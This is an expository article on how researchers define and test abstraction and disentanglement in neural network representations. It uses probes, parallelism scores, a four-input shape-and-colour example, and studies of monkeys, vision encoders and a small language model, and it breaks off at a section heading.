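# Abstraction, disentanglement and compositionality in neural network representations: definitions and tests

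## What a representation is, and the example used throughout

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a training algorithm sets so that the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. Between input and output, the network computes intermediate lists of numbers, called its representations. Many researchers study how representations encode what matters about the input, and they often describe them as abstract, disentangled or compositional. Each term names a kind of orderly structure that a representation can have or lack. A network can give the right outputs without any of these structures.

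The question arises because the designers of a network specify how it learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how such models work internally. Anyone who wants to know how a network encodes information has to measure it after training.

### Layers, encoders and factors

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one unit, or artificial neuron, and the whole list is the layer's activation vector. A vector of 100 activations is a point in a 100-dimensional space, so we can measure the distance between the activation vectors of two inputs and the direction from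 one to the other.

A layer's representation of an input is the activation vector the input produces there. The part of the network up to that layer is the encoder, and the part that turns the representation into an output is the readout. The smallest case has two layers and no nonlinearity. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, write it as h = W₁x and y = W₂h, where x is the input, h the representation and y the output. Here W₁ is the encoder and W₂ is the readout.

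A factor of variation, or factor, is a respect in which inputs differ from one another. In *Disentangled Representation Learning* (2022), Wang, Chen and colleagues use 3dshapes, a standard set of computer-drawn scenes, as an example. Each image contains thousands of pixel values, but all of them are determined by six factors, which are the size, shape and colour of an object, the colours of the wall and the floor, and the viewing angle. Photographs don't come with such a list. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) suggests pose, content, location and lighting as factors for natural images, but treats the existence of such a list as an assumption. The factors that matter for a task may not account for most of the variation in the raw data. *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) gives the example of face pictures, where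 the identity of the person can account for most of the variation between pixels even when the task is to recognise the expression.

Much of the literature uses "feature" for what is called a "factor" here, but the word's meaning varies. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses it broadly, for any concept or relation in the input that researchers try to measure in a representation or change by intervening on that representation.

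Most networks learn distributed representations, in which many units help encode each concept and each unit helps encode many concepts. A single unit therefore usually does not stand for one factor, so most of the definitions and tests concern directions in activation space, with single units as a special case.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is the basic tool for finding out what a representation contains. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) train a separate linear classifier to predict a label from one layer's activation vectors, without changing the network. The classifier can only compare weighted sums of the activations, so for two classes it draws a flat boundary between two groups of points. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.

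A probe's accuracy depends on how information is encoded as well as whether it is present. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to successive stages of ResNet-50, an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The probe's error fell almost steadily, from 99% on the raw input to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. No layer can add information about the category, because each computes its activations only from the layer before. The later layers rearrange the existing information so that a flat boundary can separate the categories more accurately. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a print-out of the image file's raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a viewer could recognize the lion only in the photograph.

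A probe's success also proves less than it may seem to. In a small network for handwritten digits, the layers' random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training. Barez and colleagues note that probing work between 2016 and 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in activations, but warn that researchers still need to ask what follows from its presence.

Researchers usually test a probe on new examples of the kinds it was trained on. A stricter test uses held-out combinations, whose features each appear in the training data but never together. For example, if the training data contain red squares, red circles and blue circles but no blue squares, the blue square is a held-out combination. Withholding blue squares only from the probe's training data is a different test from withholding them from the network's own training data.

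### Three words and how they run together

Under the simplest definitions of the three properties, a representation is abstract with respect to shape if changing a circle to a square shifts the representation in the same way for red things as for blue things. It is disentangled if shape and colour occupy separate parts of it, so changing one does not affect the other's part. It is compositional if a simple rule combines reusable pieces for "red" and "square" into the representation of a red square.

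The three terms come from different fields. Compositionality comes from the philosophy of language and mind. *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019) cites Carnap, Montague and Lewis for its formal treatment, and the 1980s debate over connectionism for doubts about whether neural networks could have it. Disentanglement comes from machine learning, where *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) made separating the factors behind the data a central goal. The geometric sense of abstraction comes from neuroscience, where *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) defined it for recordings from monkeys' brains.

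The terms have separate histories, but their uses overlap. Bernardi and colleagues remark that the format they call abstract is often called disentangled or factorised in machine learning. "Abstract" also has an older sense. For Bengio and colleagues, features are more abstract the further they are from the raw data, and more abstract features are generally unaffected by most small changes in the input. A unit that responds to squares of any colour is abstract in this sense, and a network made only of such units would discard colour altogether. In the geometric sense, an abstract representation of shape can keep colour, as long as colour does not alter the way shape is encoded. Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish invariant features, which lose information, from disentangled features, which keep it.

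People also confuse the three properties because the tidiest encoding of two factors has all of them at once, so anyone who studies only that case has no need to distinguish them. Telling them apart requires an encoding that can be made gradually less tidy.

### Four inputs and one dial

The example is a simplified version of one that Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) analyse in *How are linear representations learned?*. There are four inputs, which differ in shape s and colour c. Let s = +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and c = +1 for red and −1 for blue. The network represents each input by the vector

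z = s·a + c·b + k·s·c·n

where a, b and n are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The first term depends only on shape and the second only on colour. The third depends on the two together, and the number k sets its size. Measured along a, b and n, the four representations have these coordinates:

| Input | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 1) |
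| Blue square | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −0.5) | (1, −1, −1) |
| Red circle | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, −0.5) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 0.5) | (−1, −1, 1) |

At k = 0 the points are the corners of a flat square with sides of length 2. Inputs that share a shape or a colour are at adjacent corners, and inputs that share neither are at opposite corners, about 2.83 apart.

At k = 0.5 the four corners of the square no longer lie in one plane. One pair of opposite corners, the red square and the blue circle, has moved up along n, and the other pair has moved down. The sides have lengthened to about 2.24, while the diagonals are still 2.83.

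At k = 1, the sides are as long as the diagonals. All six distances are 2.83, so the points form a regular tetrahedron, and a red square is as far from a red circle as from a blue circle. The distances no longer depend on which inputs share a factor.

The interaction term makes the direction for shape depend on colour. Subtracting the red circle's representation from the red square's gives 2a + 2k·n, and the same subtraction for the blue inputs gives 2a − 2k·n. These differences are concept directions for shape, each measured in one context. They are equal when k = 0, and the angle between them grows as k increases.

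The example has only four points in three dimensions, but the form of its equation is quite general. Yang and colleagues show that any assignment of vectors to the four combinations of two binary factors splits, in exactly one way, into a constant, a part multiplied by s, a part multiplied by c and a part multiplied by s·c. Averages over the four inputs recover the parts. The mean of s·z is the shape part, and the mean of s·c·z is the interaction. The example sets the constant to zero, makes the parts perpendicular and gives the shape and colour parts equal length, so only k varies. In a trained network, the average representations of red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles therefore always have an interaction part, though it may be zero. A value of k above zero is realistic, because Yang and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a common type of image model, on 3dshapes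 and found that its shape directions for red and blue objects were still well short of parallel when training ended.

The equation does not specify how a, b and n are oriented relative to the axes of the network's units. If a lies along one unit's axis and b along another's, each factor has its own unit. Rotating all three vectors together can make every unit respond to a mixture of shape and colour, but it does not change the distances or angles between the four points.

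### Why accuracy cannot tell the codes apart

Suppose the network's task is to report shape and colour. Since a is perpendicular to b and n, the projection of z onto a is exactly s, and the projection onto b is exactly c. Neither depends on k. A readout that takes these two projections gives identical outputs for the square, the buckled square and the tetrahedron, so all three networks are perfectly accurate and cannot be told apart by their outputs.

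An ordinary linear probe for shape does no better at telling the three codes apart. Trained on all four points, it can classify shape without error at every value of k, and the best boundary is always the plane perpendicular to a, at distance 1 from each point. A probe for a third distinction, with red squares and blue circles in one group and the other two inputs in the other, does distinguish k = 0 from the other two codes. At k = 0 the four points form a flat square with each group on one diagonal, so no linear boundary can separate the groups, and the best linear rule gets three of the four inputs right. For any k above zero, a threshold along n gets all four right, so this probe can't distinguish k = 0.5 from k = 1. Distinguishing all three codes requires a test that compares directions between contexts, or one that fits a readout to some of the combinations and tries it on the rest.

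The same thing happens in trained networks. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether handwritten digits from 1 to 8 were odd or even and whether they were above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four. A linear classifier could recover all 35 divisions almost perfectly from the last hidden layer, so ordinary accuracy did not distinguish the two that the network had learned to report. When the researchers instead trained the classifier on some digits and tested it on others, it performed reliably above chance for only those two divisions.

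In the two-layer linear network, replacing the encoder W₁ with QW₁ and the readout W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves every output the same because the two changes cancel. Every representation, however, is rotated, stretched or sheared by Q. Moving the example from k = 0.5 to k = 1 is one such change, a stretch by a factor of two along n. Braun and colleagues also found considerable freedom in a nonlinear network. They trained one with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, plotted together, looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. They deliberately optimised the weights to produce the picture, so the result shows what is possible, not what ordinary training tends to produce.

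Conversely, changing only the readout can alter what a network does without changing its representations. In the example with k = 1, if the readout projects z onto n instead of a, its output indicates whether s and c have the same sign instead of indicating shape, but the four points do not move.

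## Abstraction: the same distinction encoded the same way in every context

A representation is abstract with respect to a factor if a rule fitted to read that factor in some contexts also works in contexts not used to fit it. In the running example, the factor is shape and the contexts are the two colours. Shape is abstract if a linear probe trained only to distinguish red squares from red circles can also distinguish blue squares from blue circles. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (2024) explains the idea with nearly the same stimuli, triangles and circles in red and blue.

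Bernardi and colleagues define abstraction in terms of conditions, where a condition is one combination of factor values, such as "red square". They call a variable abstract if probes for it transfer to conditions the probes weren't trained on significantly better than they would if the points for the conditions lay at random positions.

A network could meet this definition for shape by discarding all information about colour. But as Benna pointed out in *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), discarding all information about individual examples allows only one abstract variable. The flat square at k = 0 allows two, since a shape probe transfers between colours and a colour probe transfers between shapes.

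Other researchers do use "abstraction" to mean discarding detail. One example is John Wentworth's natural latent, which *Natural Latents* (2025) develops. A natural latent is a variable that accounts for everything several parts of the world have in common and that can be worked out from only some of those parts. For example, if 2,000 tosses of a bent coin are split into two halves, the coin's bias accounts for all the information one half gives about the other, and either half is enough to estimate the bias closely. The order of heads and tails is discarded. This definition puts no condition on vectors or angles, so a network could encode the bias in a different direction in every context and still encode the natural latent. In another usage, a simple causal model is an abstraction of a detailed one if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. Researchers test explanations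 of language models this way, as a later section describes.

### Cross-condition generalisation, step by step

Bernardi and colleagues call their score cross-condition generalisation performance, or CCGP. Their monkey experiment had eight conditions, and they calculated the score like this:

1. Divide the eight conditions into two groups of four. There are 35 such splits, and each stands for a variable that the brain might encode.
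2. Train a linear probe to tell the two groups apart, using three conditions from each group.
3. Test the probe on the remaining condition from each group.
4. Repeat for all 16 choices of held-out conditions and average the accuracies.
5. Compare the average with the scores from artificial data in which the eight clouds of points have moved to random places.

CCGP therefore tests a probe on held-out combinations. With four conditions, the probe is trained on one colour and tested on the other. Suppose it is trained on the red square at (1, 1, k) and the red circle at (−1, 1, −k). The best boundary is perpendicular to the line joining them, so the probe adds the first coordinate to k times the third and classifies the input as a square if the total is positive. The total is 1 − k² for a blue square, at (1, −1, −k), and −(1 − k²) for a blue circle. The probe classifies both correctly for any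 k below 1. At k = 1 both totals are zero, so it performs at chance, and above 1 it misclassifies both.

The procedure withholds conditions only from the probe, and Bernardi and colleagues' monkeys had already experienced all eight conditions many times. The researchers assumed that transfer to conditions new to the probe is a good proxy for transfer to truly new situations, but said this may not always hold.

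### The parallelism score

Whether the probe transfers depends mainly on the angle between the two concept directions for shape. In the example these are 2a + 2k·n for red and 2a − 2k·n for blue. Their dot product is 4 − 4k², and each has length 2√(1 + k²), so the cosine of the angle between them is

(1 − k²) / (1 + k²).

The cosine is 1 at k = 0, 0.6 at k = 0.5 and 0 at k = 1. Yang and colleagues call it the abstraction score, α. The linear representation hypothesis, a claim about language models discussed later, also requires α to be exactly 1 for a concept with two values.

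Bernardi and colleagues' parallelism score extends the cosine to more conditions. They pair each condition on one side of a split with a condition on the other side, take the difference within each pair, and average the cosines between these differences. Eight conditions give four differences and six cosines. They can be paired in 24 ways, and the score is the highest average among these, because the researchers did not want to assume which conditions belong together. The running example allows only two pairings. Pairing within colours gives the formula above, and pairing across colours gives 0 at every k. Once k passes 1, the score therefore stays at 0, while α, which always pairs within colours, turns negative, which shows that the direction has reversed.

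Yang and colleagues derived a formula that connects the cosine to the probe's errors. If a probe learns shape from red inputs, its error rate on blue inputs is approximately

Φ(−α·d / 2σ),

where d is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, σ is the spread of blue inputs along the probe's direction, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The reasoning is short. Seen along the red direction, the two blue groups are only α·d apart, so each sits α·d/2 from the midpoint between them, and an error occurs when noise carries an input across that midpoint. The table applies the formula to the running example, with noise of standard deviation 0.5 in every direction. Its last row is for the mixed split, which puts red squares and blue circles in one group and the other two conditions in the other.

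| | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between shape directions | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Red-trained shape probe, error on new red inputs | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Same probe, error on blue inputs | 2.3% | 9.0% | 50% | 92% |
| Probe along n for the mixed split, error | 50% | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |

As k grows, the probe gets better on red inputs and worse on blue ones. The interaction term pushes red squares and red circles further apart, so anyone who tested the probe only on red inputs would think the representation was improving.

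Error rates above 50% occur in real data. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) reports a probe trained to decode from a person's neurons whether that person's own position was on the left or right of a screen. The probe had a CCGP of 0.73 when tested on neural activity for the position of the prey the person had chosen. For the prey the person had not chosen, its CCGP was 0.32, well below the chance level of 0.5, because the neurons encoded left and right for that prey along a partly reversed direction.

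High parallelism does not guarantee high CCGP. Suppose k = 0, but the vector for colour is a + b instead of b. The shape direction is still 2a for both colours, so the parallelism score is 1. Measured along a, the red square is now at 2 and the red circle at 0, so the probe's threshold is 1. The blue square is at 0 and the blue circle at −2, so the probe classifies both as circles. The four points here form a parallelogram rather than a rectangle. Bernardi and colleagues describe this case and two others. The test conditions may lie much closer together than the training conditions, so the same noise causes more errors. Noise that is larger in some directions than in others can also tilt the probe's boundary. Yang and colleagues' formula describes an easier test than CCGP because it moves the threshold to the midpoint of the blue groups, which avoids the parallelogram problem but requires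 some knowledge of where those groups are.

### Shattering dimensionality, and why it pulls the other way

A task may require the mixed split, even though it doesn't help with naming shapes. For example, an animal might have to press a button only for red squares and blue circles. Shattering dimensionality measures how many different splits a linear probe can read from a representation. Bernardi and colleagues define it as the probe's accuracy averaged over all the ways to divide the conditions into two equal groups. When each split is either easy or impossible to read, this average reflects the share of splits the probe can read.

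Four conditions can be divided into equal halves in three ways: by shape, by colour and by the mixed split. Without noise, raising k above zero makes the mixed split readable, so the share of readable splits rises from two thirds to all of them. The interaction term that makes the mixed split readable also turns the two shape directions away from each other, which is why it conflicts with abstraction. The loss of readable splits under perfect abstraction grows with the number of conditions, because the share of splits that a flat, factor-by-factor arrangement allows can fall exponentially.

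The conflict between the two abilities is only partial. With the noise level in the table, k = 0.5 gives a 9% error when shape transfers to blue and a 16% error on the mixed split. Bernardi and colleagues found a similar compromise in the brains of two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. A correct response earned a drink for two of the images. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning for all four images at once, so the monkeys had to track which set of rules, or context, applied. Four images in two contexts make the eight conditions. The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex.

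Before the monkeys had responded to a new image, probes could decode most of the 35 splits in every area, and the shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75. Very few splits were abstract. Context and whether the previous trial had brought a reward were abstract in all three areas. Probes could decode the previous action in the hippocampus, but it was not abstract there. To check whether the neurons might have a perfectly factorised code, the researchers simulated one by placing the eight conditions at the corners of a box and adjusting its sides to match the measured CCGP. The shattering dimensionality was lower in all of the simulations than in the monkeys.

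After an image appeared, a probe could read context from the dorsolateral prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy, but CCGP for context there was at chance, as in the k = 1 case. In the three areas, CCGP for context was 0.07 to 0.11 lower on trials the monkeys got wrong than on trials they got right. Ordinary accuracy did not fall significantly, but this is weak evidence that the two measures differ. Ordinary accuracy also fell by 0.07 in the hippocampus and 0.06 in the dorsolateral area, and the margins of error were too wide to distinguish these falls from zero.

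### Training on many tasks

Bernardi and colleagues' digit network suggests that abstraction can come from the tasks a network is trained to perform. The digit images did not favour one split over another, and the two splits that became abstract were the two the network had to report. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, asked how many such tasks a network needs to develop abstract representations.

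Johnston and Fusi began with five continuous hidden variables and trained one network to scramble them. It spread them over nearly 200 dimensions, with about 4% of its units active for any one input, and probes trained in one half of the space of variables did badly in the other half. A second network received this scrambled input and learned a number of yes-or-no tasks. In each task, it had to classify which side of a random flat boundary through the space of the five variables an input was on. Johnston and Fusi then measured abstraction in the layer before the output, again by training a probe on one half of the space and testing it on the other, using a task the network had not been trained on.

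With a single task, the network's representations collapsed onto a line and lost most of the information the task did not require. Abstraction appeared once there were about as many tasks as variables, and transfer accuracy passed 90% with eight tasks. In a stricter test, a linear probe had to predict a variable's exact value in the untrained half. With nine tasks, the probe explained more than 80% of the variance, although the network had been trained only with yes-or-no answers.

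The last layer computes each answer as a weighted sum of the representation, so training favours representations that let it compute all the correct answers this way. There may be 50 answers, but they all depend on the same five variables, so they vary along roughly five shared dimensions. Training strengthens this five-dimensional part of the representation until it dominates the rest, and this part is close to a linear copy of the variables.

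If this account is right, abstraction should fail when the tasks have no structure in common. Johnston and Fusi tested this by dividing the space of variables into a grid and randomly assigning each cell to "yes" or "no". The answers to two such tasks are almost unrelated, so a network trained only on these tasks needs about one dimension per task, and it did not represent the variables abstractly. When the network learned 15 ordinary tasks alongside more than 45 grid tasks, the representation stayed strongly abstract, with a smaller nonlinear part added for the grid tasks. This combines a flat arrangement with an interaction term, as in the running example at a moderate k.

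The result also held in less artificial settings. When each task applied in only part of the space, the network needed 14 tasks instead of eight or nine. Networks that learned from rewards by trial and error became abstract at around ten tasks. Johnston and Fusi also tested pictures of chairs and simple shapes, which they first passed through an image classifier. Neither the pixels nor the classifier's representations were abstract with respect to position, size or rotation, but a small network that learned several tasks on top of the classifier developed representations that were. The method worked less well when a linear probe could not read the variables from the inputs, and Johnston and Fusi suggest that this initial readability may be a precondition.

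One prediction is that an animal will form abstract representations only of the variables its tasks depend on. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (2026) offers some support. The researchers recorded neurons while animals learned a task in which colour signalled the context, blue or green in one set of stimuli and pink or khaki in another. Early in learning, a neuron's preference for one context in the first set did not predict its preference in the second. By the end, the two preferences had a correlation of 0.37, and a probe trained to decode context from one set worked on the other.

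### What fixes the amount of abstraction

Yang and colleagues derive exactly how abstract a two-layer linear network with two binary factors becomes when its tasks are only partly clean, and how its abstraction changes during training. Neither can be predicted by counting tasks. The results assume that the readout is always the best one for the current representation, and that the shape, colour and interaction parts are perpendicular, as in the running example.

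Their central quantity is ν, the strength of the interaction part divided by the strength of the shape part, where strength means squared length. In the example ν is k², and α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), as before. The inputs have their own ratio, ν_x, and so do the targets, the outputs that the network learns to produce, with ratio ν_y. At the end of training, the cosine settles at

α = (1 − √(ν_x·ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x·ν_y)).

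Yang and colleagues call this the terminal abstraction law. It follows from how fast each part of the representation grows. Let q be the strength of one part, and let p be the product of that part's strengths in the inputs and in the targets. Then q grows at the rate 2γpq/(1 + γq)², where γ is a constant that is larger when the training penalty on large readout weights is weaker. Late in training, q is large, so the rate is close to 2p/(γq). This means q² grows in proportion to p. Therefore q is proportional to √p, and the ratio between the interaction and shape parts approaches √(ν_x·ν_y).

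In the running example, k² in the trained representation equals the inputs' k times the targets' k. If the inputs form a tetrahedron (k = 1) and the targets have k = 0.5, the cosine after training is 0.33, compared with 0 for the inputs and 0.6 for the targets. If the targets are plain labels for shape and colour, their k is 0 and abstraction becomes perfect whatever the inputs' k. Networks trained to predict the next word do not have such simple targets.

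Early in training, while q is small, it instead grows almost exponentially, at a rate close to 2γpq, and the part with the larger p grows faster. If that is the shape part, the representation becomes more abstract than it will eventually be, and the interaction part catches up later. Smaller initial weights make the exponential phase longer and bring α closer to 1. The time α spends near 1 grows without limit as the initial weights shrink, so a network can look perfectly abstract at any ordinary stopping point even though its eventual α is much lower.

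Adding hidden layers brings the final layer's ν closer to ν_y, so it increases abstraction only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. With L hidden layers that share the growth equally, the final layer's ν is ν_x to the power 1/(L + 1) times ν_y to the power L/(L + 1). For the same inputs and targets as above, the final cosine rises from 0.33 with one hidden layer to 0.48 with three, and approaches 0.6 as more are added.

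Yang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on 3dshapes and found the same patterns as in the theory. Peak abstraction was lower in networks with larger initial weights, deeper networks ended more abstract, and in an eight-block network abstraction rose from early blocks to late ones. Public recordings from macaque monkeys show a similar rise along the visual pathway. The researchers used pictures from four categories (boats, tables, fruits and animals) that differ in whether the thing is natural and whether it has limbs. For both distinctions, the cosine was about 0.68 higher in the later area, IT, than in the earlier area, V4. Probes trained on each distinction in one context and tested in the other were right 60% and 66% of the time in IT but 37% and 39% of the time in V4, which suggests that the directions in V4 partly reverse between contexts.

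### Nonlinear layers, and checks in DINOv3 and Gemma 4

Real networks pass their weighted sums through nonlinear functions. For very wide two-layer networks, Yang and colleagues proved that two common kinds of function, the ReLU family and the S-shaped error function, never move the cosine away from zero and usually shrink it. If the weighted sums are somewhat abstract, the activations that come out of the function are at most equally abstract. The ReLU also changes where training ends up. Clean labels no longer guarantee perfect abstraction, which now requires that the interaction part of the inputs be no stronger than the shape part. If it is far stronger, α tends towards −1. (This result assumes that shape and colour are equally strong.)

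Because of this shrinkage, switching off one nonlinearity in a trained network and measuring the representation just after it may give better concept directions. Yang and colleagues tried this on DINOv3, a vision model from Meta that learns from images without labels. Using 4,000 images from 3dshapes, they replaced the nonlinear function in each of the model's 24 blocks, one block at a time, with a function that returns its input unchanged. In every block, the shape directions for red and blue objects became more parallel or stayed the same.

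They repeated the test on Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model from Google. The concepts were 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, each with 80 word pairs. Each word pair is a separate context, and the score is the average cosine between the differences for two word pairs, taken over all 3,160 combinations. Removing the nonlinearity in the last block raised the score for all 18 concepts, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. The accuracy of a probe trained on 40 of the word pairs and tested on the other 40 rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, although it fell slightly for one concept, French to Spanish.

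The gain is small, and the starting values are more informative. A cosine of 0.207 means that the differences within two word pairs typically point in directions 78 degrees apart, far from parallel, yet the probe was right 94% of the time. It could do this because it learned from 40 contexts at once, and averaging many differences cancels what is peculiar to each word and keeps the small part they share. A probe trained on only one context, like the red-trained probe in the example, cannot average across contexts.

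### Does a vision model have one direction for "three"?

The contexts in these tests have so far been fairly similar, such as red and blue versions of the same shapes. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, used contexts that differ much more. A handwritten 3, a hand with three raised fingers, three dots and three rendered spheres all show the number three, but their pixels have little in common. The researchers call each such family of images a regime, and they tested whether the change from two to three has a consistent direction within each regime and whether that direction is the same across regimes.

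The study tested 46 vision encoders. Some had learned from category labels, some from images alone, and the CLIP and SigLIP models from matching images with captions. The tests covered ten concepts: number, age (in faces and in hands), object identity (in photographs and in drawings, for example) and seven attributes such as clean or dirty (in kitchens and in carpets, for example).

Photographs rarely come in pairs that differ in only one factor, so the researchers constructed approximate pairs. Within a regime, they matched images of two to images of three to minimize the total distance between partners in the model's representation. The difference between two partners is an estimate of the concept direction. Direction consistency within a regime is the average cosine between each difference and the mean of the others. Across regimes, it is the average cosine between each difference in one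 regime and the mean difference in another.

For comparison, they calculated the same score for randomly drawn pairs of images, and they counted a result as significant only if it passed a test corrected for the number of regime pairs. The fragmentation score is the share of cross-regime results that fail this test. A score of 0 means every regime's direction is detectable in every other regime, and a score of 1 means no regime's direction is detectable in any other.

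| Change | Significant within regimes | Significant across regimes | Correlation between the two, across models (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 100.0% | 99.3% | 0.89 |
| Young to old | 100.0% | 94.6% | 0.53 |
| Foggy to sunny | 99.6% | 85.5% | 0.77 |
| Ancient to modern | 100.0% | 81.7% | 0.57 |
| Bright to dark | 99.5% | 77.2% | 0.79 |
| Ripe to unripe | 100.0% | 68.5% | 0.38 |
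| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% | 0.59 |
| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% | 0.68 |
| Cooked to raw | 97.8% | 44.7% | 0.51 |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% | 0.52 |
| All concepts | 99.1% | 52.2% | |

Almost every model has a detectable direction for almost every concept within a regime, but only about half of the tests across regimes detect anything shared. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern fragmented linearity. They suggest that dogs, horses and old age do well in the tests across regimes because their visual cues stay the same. For example, old faces and old hands both have wrinkles, but three dots and a handwritten 3 share no such cue.

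The percentages are not strictly comparable between concepts, because object identity had about 151 images for each regime and value and the seven attributes had 30, so the tests for objects could detect weaker effects. The gap between "foggy to sunny" and "dry to wet" is more reliable evidence, since both come from the same collection and have the same number of images per group.

Fragmentation scores can differ more between models than between concepts. For "two to three", a vision transformer trained on category labels scored 0.67, meaning that 8 of its 12 cross-regime results were no better than chance, while a CLIP model scored 0. For "clean to dirty", the vision transformer scored 0.92 and the CLIP model 0.08.

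Regimes with a fragmentation score of 0 can still have different directions. The CLIP model's consistency for number ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 within regimes but only from 0.08 to 0.29 across them. If two regimes had exactly the same direction, the cross-regime score would equal the within-regime score. Dividing the cross-regime score by the within-regime score therefore gives a rough estimate of the cosine between the two average directions, which is what the parallelism score measures. For dots and spheres, this estimate is about 0.1 in the label-trained transformer, 0.2 in DINOv3, 0.4 in the CLIP model and 0.7 in a SigLIP model. The CLIP model's directions for "one more dot" and "one more sphere" are therefore detectably related but about 66 degrees apart.

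For all ten concepts, the models with the most consistent directions within regimes also tended to have the most consistent directions across regimes. Sonthalia and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other. Training on captions could plausibly produce both, by the mechanism that Johnston and Fusi describe. Captions may use the word "three" for fingers, dots and spheres, so the task of matching images to captions depends on number in every regime. A model trained only to sort photographs into object categories has no such task.

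Finally, the researchers used each regime's direction as a probe in the other regimes. Models with more consistent directions across regimes had more accurate probes, with rank correlations of 0.77 for number, 0.66 for cleanliness and 0.53 for fog and sun. As in Yang and colleagues' formula, transfer was easier because the researchers centred the probe on the new regime before each test, using five images of each value. A model could therefore do well here and still fail the stricter CCGP test, in which the threshold has to transfer along with the direction.

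## Disentanglement: three definitions that disagree

A disentangled code keeps shape and colour in separate parts of the representation, but researchers disagree about what a separate part is. Depending on the definition, it is a unit or block of units, a subspace that only one kind of change can affect, or a direction perpendicular to the others. The running example at k = 0 can satisfy all three definitions, so telling them apart requires harder cases.

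### A unit or a block of units for each factor

Most of the machine-learning literature follows Bengio and colleagues' definition. In Wang and colleagues' wording, a disentangled representation separates the "distinct, independent and informative" factors behind the data. Each unit responds to one factor and hardly reacts to the others, though some methods give each factor a block of several units.

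Many of these methods are variational autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. In the variational kind, the encoder outputs a probability distribution for the list, and training minimises

reconstruction error + β × divergence,

where the divergence measures how far that distribution is from a set of independent standard normal variables. The original method has β = 1. A larger β, as in the β-VAE, pushes the units towards independence but makes the reconstructions worse. The hope is that independent units will turn out to encode separate factors, which a later section examines.

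Researchers split this ideal into three qualities. A code is modular if each unit or block carries at most one factor, compact if each factor sits in only one unit, and explicit if the factors can be recovered from the code. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) found that everyone agreed on modularity but disagreed about compactness and about whether the recovery must be linear.

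### A subspace for each kind of transformation

Higgins and colleagues start from changes to the world instead of a list of factors. In their example, an object can move left, right, up and down on an N by N grid, and its colour can step around a circle of N hues. If the object leaves one side of the grid, it comes back on the opposite side.

The possible changes form a group, which means that one change followed by another is also in the set, doing nothing is in the set, and every change can be undone. This group is the direct product of three subgroups: horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. Every change is therefore a unique combination of one element from each subgroup, and the order in which they are applied makes no difference.

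A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets three conditions:

1. Every change g to the world has a matching change to the representation. The rule that matches them is called an action of the group.
2. The encoder f respects the action, so that f(g·w) = g·f(w) for every state w of the world. Changing the world and then encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then changing the code.
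3. The representation space divides into subspaces, and each subgroup moves only its own subspace.

In the running example, the group consists of a shape swap, a colour swap, both swaps together and no swap. A colour swap must not change the part of the representation in the shape subspace, so that part can depend only on shape. Likewise, the part in the colour subspace can depend only on colour. The representation is therefore the sum of a shape vector and a colour vector, with no interaction term. The flat square passes, and every representation with k above zero fails.

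The linear version of the definition adds that each change must act on the representation as multiplication by a matrix. The flat square passes this too, because a shape swap multiplies the coordinate along a by −1. In the grid world, if the code stores the horizontal position x as a single number, a step to the right adds 1, except at the edge, where it subtracts N − 1, and no matrix does that. Higgins and colleagues instead place each position on a circle, at the angle 360x/N degrees, so that every step to the right is the same rotation. Each circle takes two numbers, so the three factors take six.

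*Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) argues that a linear code needs four numbers for a simpler world with two position coordinates and no colour, although two numbers are enough to describe the state. If the code used only one number for x, a linear step could only multiply it by a constant r. The object returns to its starting position after N steps, so rᴺ must equal 1. If r = 1, the code never changes. The proof omits r = −1, which satisfies the equation when N is even, but that code only distinguishes odd positions from even ones.

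### Perpendicular directions, whatever the units do

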